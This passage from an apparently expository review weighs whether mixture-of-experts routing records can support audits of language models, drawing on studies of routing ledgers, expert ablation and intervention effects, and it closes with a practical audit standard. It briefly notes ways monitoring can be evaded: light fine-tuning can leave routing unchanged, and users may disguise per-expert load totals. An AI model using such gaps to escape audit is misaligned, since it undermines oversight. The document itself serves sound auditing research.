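Suppose three earlier layers contributed +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1 to the gap, so the state favours expert a by 0.4. If the ordinary hidden vector favours expert b by 0.3, expert a wins by 0.1. The ledger accounts for the 0.4 exactly but does not explain the 0.3 from the hidden vector.

The trained routers relied heavily on the state. When Javat and Kazakov removed its effect from one router at a time, the selected pair of experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in models built from SmolLM2 and 69.9% in models built from Gemma. More than 90% of the total contribution in the ledger came from updates before the latest one, so the routers used a longer history.

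One experiment tested whether the ledger identifies the updates that matter most. It removed one update at a time, let the rest of the model recompute, and measured the effect on a later decision. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured effects and each of three predictions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prediction | SmolLM2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 0.187 | 0.341 |
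| Entry in the ledger | 0.369 | 0.823 |
| Update multiplied by its gradient | 0.769 | 0.890 |

The ledger predicted well for Gemma but poorly for SmolLM2. Its entries give only each update's direct contribution, but removing an update also changes the experts selected in between, the hidden vectors and the later updates. In the example, removing the +0.5 might turn the following −0.2 into +0.2. Gradients estimate some of these indirect effects, which would explain why gradients predict better.

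The models are small, with about 1.4 billion parameters, and select two of 16 experts per token. The comparison of rankings covers 96 decisions per model and one of the three training runs. The state added less than 1% to the computation and hardly changed how well the models predicted text, but the benchmark results for Gemma were too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than one point.

Existing models don't have such a ledger, and adding one would require further training, but an auditor may not need it. On ordinary versions of the same models, a method that reconstructs the influences on routing afterwards reached average correlations of 0.57 and 0.62, and a gradient-based method reached 0.72 and 0.78. These correlations are for rankings of different components, so they can't be compared to decide which approach is better, but they show that useful tracing is possible without changing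 the router.

### Does frequent use show that an expert matters?

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether experts with a large share of the tokens, or a large weight in the mixture, do more important work. They ranked experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by four common measures: how often the router selects an expert, the average size of its output, how much that size varies, and its average weight when selected.

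For each measure, they picked 200 tokens in each of five layers. They removed each token's highest-ranked selected expert and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token, then did the same with the lowest-ranked. If the measure is useful, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually worsen the prediction more.

None of the 60 combinations of measure, layer and model passed the researchers' test for a reliable effect. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences were normally distributed, an average difference of that size would mean the higher-ranked expert mattered more for only about 59% of tokens.

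A weak relationship may still exist. By a count of the published results, 44 of the 60 differences were in the expected direction, including all six that were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. This isn't proof, because the 60 results aren't fully independent, but the data are at least as consistent with a small effect as with none. Either way, the measures are far too weak to identify the expert responsible for a particular answer.

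A token-specific measure did slightly better. In OLMoE's last layer, the expert with the highest weight for a token mattered 0.231 standard deviations more than the one with the lowest. This was the only reliable effect, and it didn't appear in the other two models.

Engmann and colleagues attribute much of the result to redundancy among experts. In the early and middle OLMoE layers they tested, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the average prediction loss by at most 0.083, which cuts the correct token's probability by about 8%. In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431, which cuts that probability by about 35%. A minority of tokens caused this larger increase. The median loss in that layer rose by less than 0.02, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens the loss rose by at least 2.6, which makes the correct token about 14 times less likely.

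The test covered next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that some experts are critical for refusals. That evidence comes from switching experts off, the kind of test needed to support a causal claim.

### Does a change of route change the answer?

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, compared runs of the same model on a question with and without a worked example in front of it. The example changes both the hidden vectors and the experts that receive them. Writing g and h for the mixture weights and hidden vector without the example, and g′ and h′ for those with it, the change in a layer's output splits exactly into two parts:

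routing part = Σ (g′_i − g_i) E_i(h)

content part = Σ g′_i (E_i(h′) − E_i(h))

The routing part is the effect of sending the old vector to the new experts, and the content part is the effect of giving those experts the new vector instead.

In seven models, routing changes were equivalent to 8.5–13.9% of the layer's output, but only 1.9–6.1% of the much larger vector that carries the token through the model, to which the layer adds its output. Comparing routes alone would have ranked the models wrongly. Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the largest routing changes relative to the layer's output but the smallest relative to the vector passed on.

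In three models, the researchers then added the routing part to runs without the worked example. This changed the most likely next token at 3.1–4.0% of positions, less than half as many as the worked example changed. Random changes of the same size had 58–74% as much effect as the routing part, so a large part of its effect came from its size and not from which experts were involved. The content part had a far larger effect than random changes of its own size.

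These tests cover one kind of change in models whose weights stay fixed. They don't show that routing drift is harmless after fine-tuning or during reinforcement learning, where mismatched experts can lead to collapse. But a 10% change in routing doesn't mean a 10% change in behaviour. Caruzzo and colleagues recommend using routing differences to locate a change, then measuring how much of it reaches the rest of the model, and intervening directly if the decision matters.

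Interventions also need care, because changing one expert can change which experts run later. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced one selected expert in each of two or three layers before a model answered a multiple-choice question. In 91.5% of interventions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% on Gemma4-26B-A4B, this changed the set of experts in at least one later layer where routing was free to change. The average number of later layers affected was 3.2 for Qwen and 2.3 for Gemma.

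These percentages don't measure how much the answer changed. To study that, Xu and colleagues repeated every intervention with the later experts held fixed and measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the main alternative.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, later experts free to change | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average effect, later experts fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
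| Average difference between the two for the same intervention | 0.058 | 0.123 |

Holding the later experts fixed reduced the average effect by less than 10%. But the effect of a single intervention typically changed by more than half of the average effect in Qwen and almost a third in Gemma. Some effects grew and others shrank, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. If an auditor replaces an expert and the score falls by 0.1, part of that fall may come from experts elsewhere in the model. Running the test both with and without the later experts held fixed separates that part from the rest of the effect.

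### The case for and the case against

The best argument for auditing routing is that records of expert selection are exact, compact and part of the computation, so an auditor doesn't have to trust a model's own explanation of its answer. Routing profiles can identify some kinds of text and help detect harmful requests. Routing also affects behaviour, as Liang and colleagues showed by undoing much of OLMoE's safety training when they restored its original routing.

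Routing's sensitivity to weight changes can be useful to an auditor. When Felicio compressed two models to 4 bits, about half of the routing decisions changed, far more than change when a different program runs the same weights. An auditor with a fixed set of test texts could therefore probably detect that a provider had quietly replaced an approved model with a compressed copy. Light fine-tuning would be harder to detect, since it can leave most routing decisions unchanged.

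A model's behavior can change while its routing stays the same. The route shows which experts received a vector, not what the vector contained, and fine-tuning can change what an expert does without changing which tokens it gets. The provider already has the prompt and the answer, which are more direct evidence of harmful use. The main reason to audit routing instead is privacy, but detailed routing records can reveal nearly the whole text. Recording only the total number of tokens each expert received is more private, but users may be able to disguise those totals.

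The case against using routing in audits is stronger for judging requests and answers, because an expert's load is at best an indirect sign of something an auditor could check in the text. But the case for using it is stronger when an auditor needs to check which model ran or where an update changed it, since an answer may look normal even when a different model produced it.

### A practical standard

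The evidence so far supports a standard that any audit of routing could follow.

1. Record the routes during the run. For each token and layer, the system stores the selected experts, their weights in the mixture and the two scores on either side of the cutoff. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 16-bit numbers, the two scores would add 192 bytes per token to the 768 bytes for the experts, and the weights another 768.
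2. Fix and report the conditions. These include the exact weights, the software, the hardware, the number format and the size and contents of the batch. The report should also state whether the system limits expert capacity or uses batch-aware routing, since either can change a token's experts for reasons unrelated to its own text.
3. Run an identical-run control. The auditor runs the same text twice under the same conditions, then again among different requests. The first comparison shows whether the set-up is repeatable, and the second shows how much other users' requests can change the result.
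4. Report the routing margins. A change between two nearly tied experts needs less explanation than a change across a wide gap, so a single overall percentage isn't enough.
5. Test the claim itself. A claim about a kind of text needs new samples of that text. A detector needs realistic traffic and users who try to avoid it. A causal claim needs interventions, with a control that changes the same number of random experts.
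6. Repeat the validation after every change to the weights.

In an invented example, an auditor runs the same 1,000 tokens through a model before and after fine-tuning and compares 48,000 routing decisions. As controls, the auditor first runs the original model twice under identical conditions, and all the decisions match. Running it again with different requests in the batch changes 480 decisions, 470 of which had a margin below 0.02. After fine-tuning, 12,000 decisions are different, and 7,000 of those had a margin above 0.02 in the original model. Other requests in the batch could explain only a small part of that change, so the auditor can attribute most of it to fine-tuning. If different requests in the batch had changed 11,000 decisions, the same 12,000 would have been very weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the routing.

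The validation must be repeated after training because the share of experts kept varies widely, from about 95% in one model to less than half in another. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* also advises measuring drift separately after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since the right way to handle the router in one stage can't be inferred from another. Compression and updates to a balancing bias also require repeating the validation.

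An auditor can begin by comparing the routes for a fixed set of texts, which takes little compute. If many routes have changed, the auditor can't rely on the old expert labels and detection thresholds. Even if few have changed, the auditor has to repeat the tests of behaviour, because the same experts may now compute something different.
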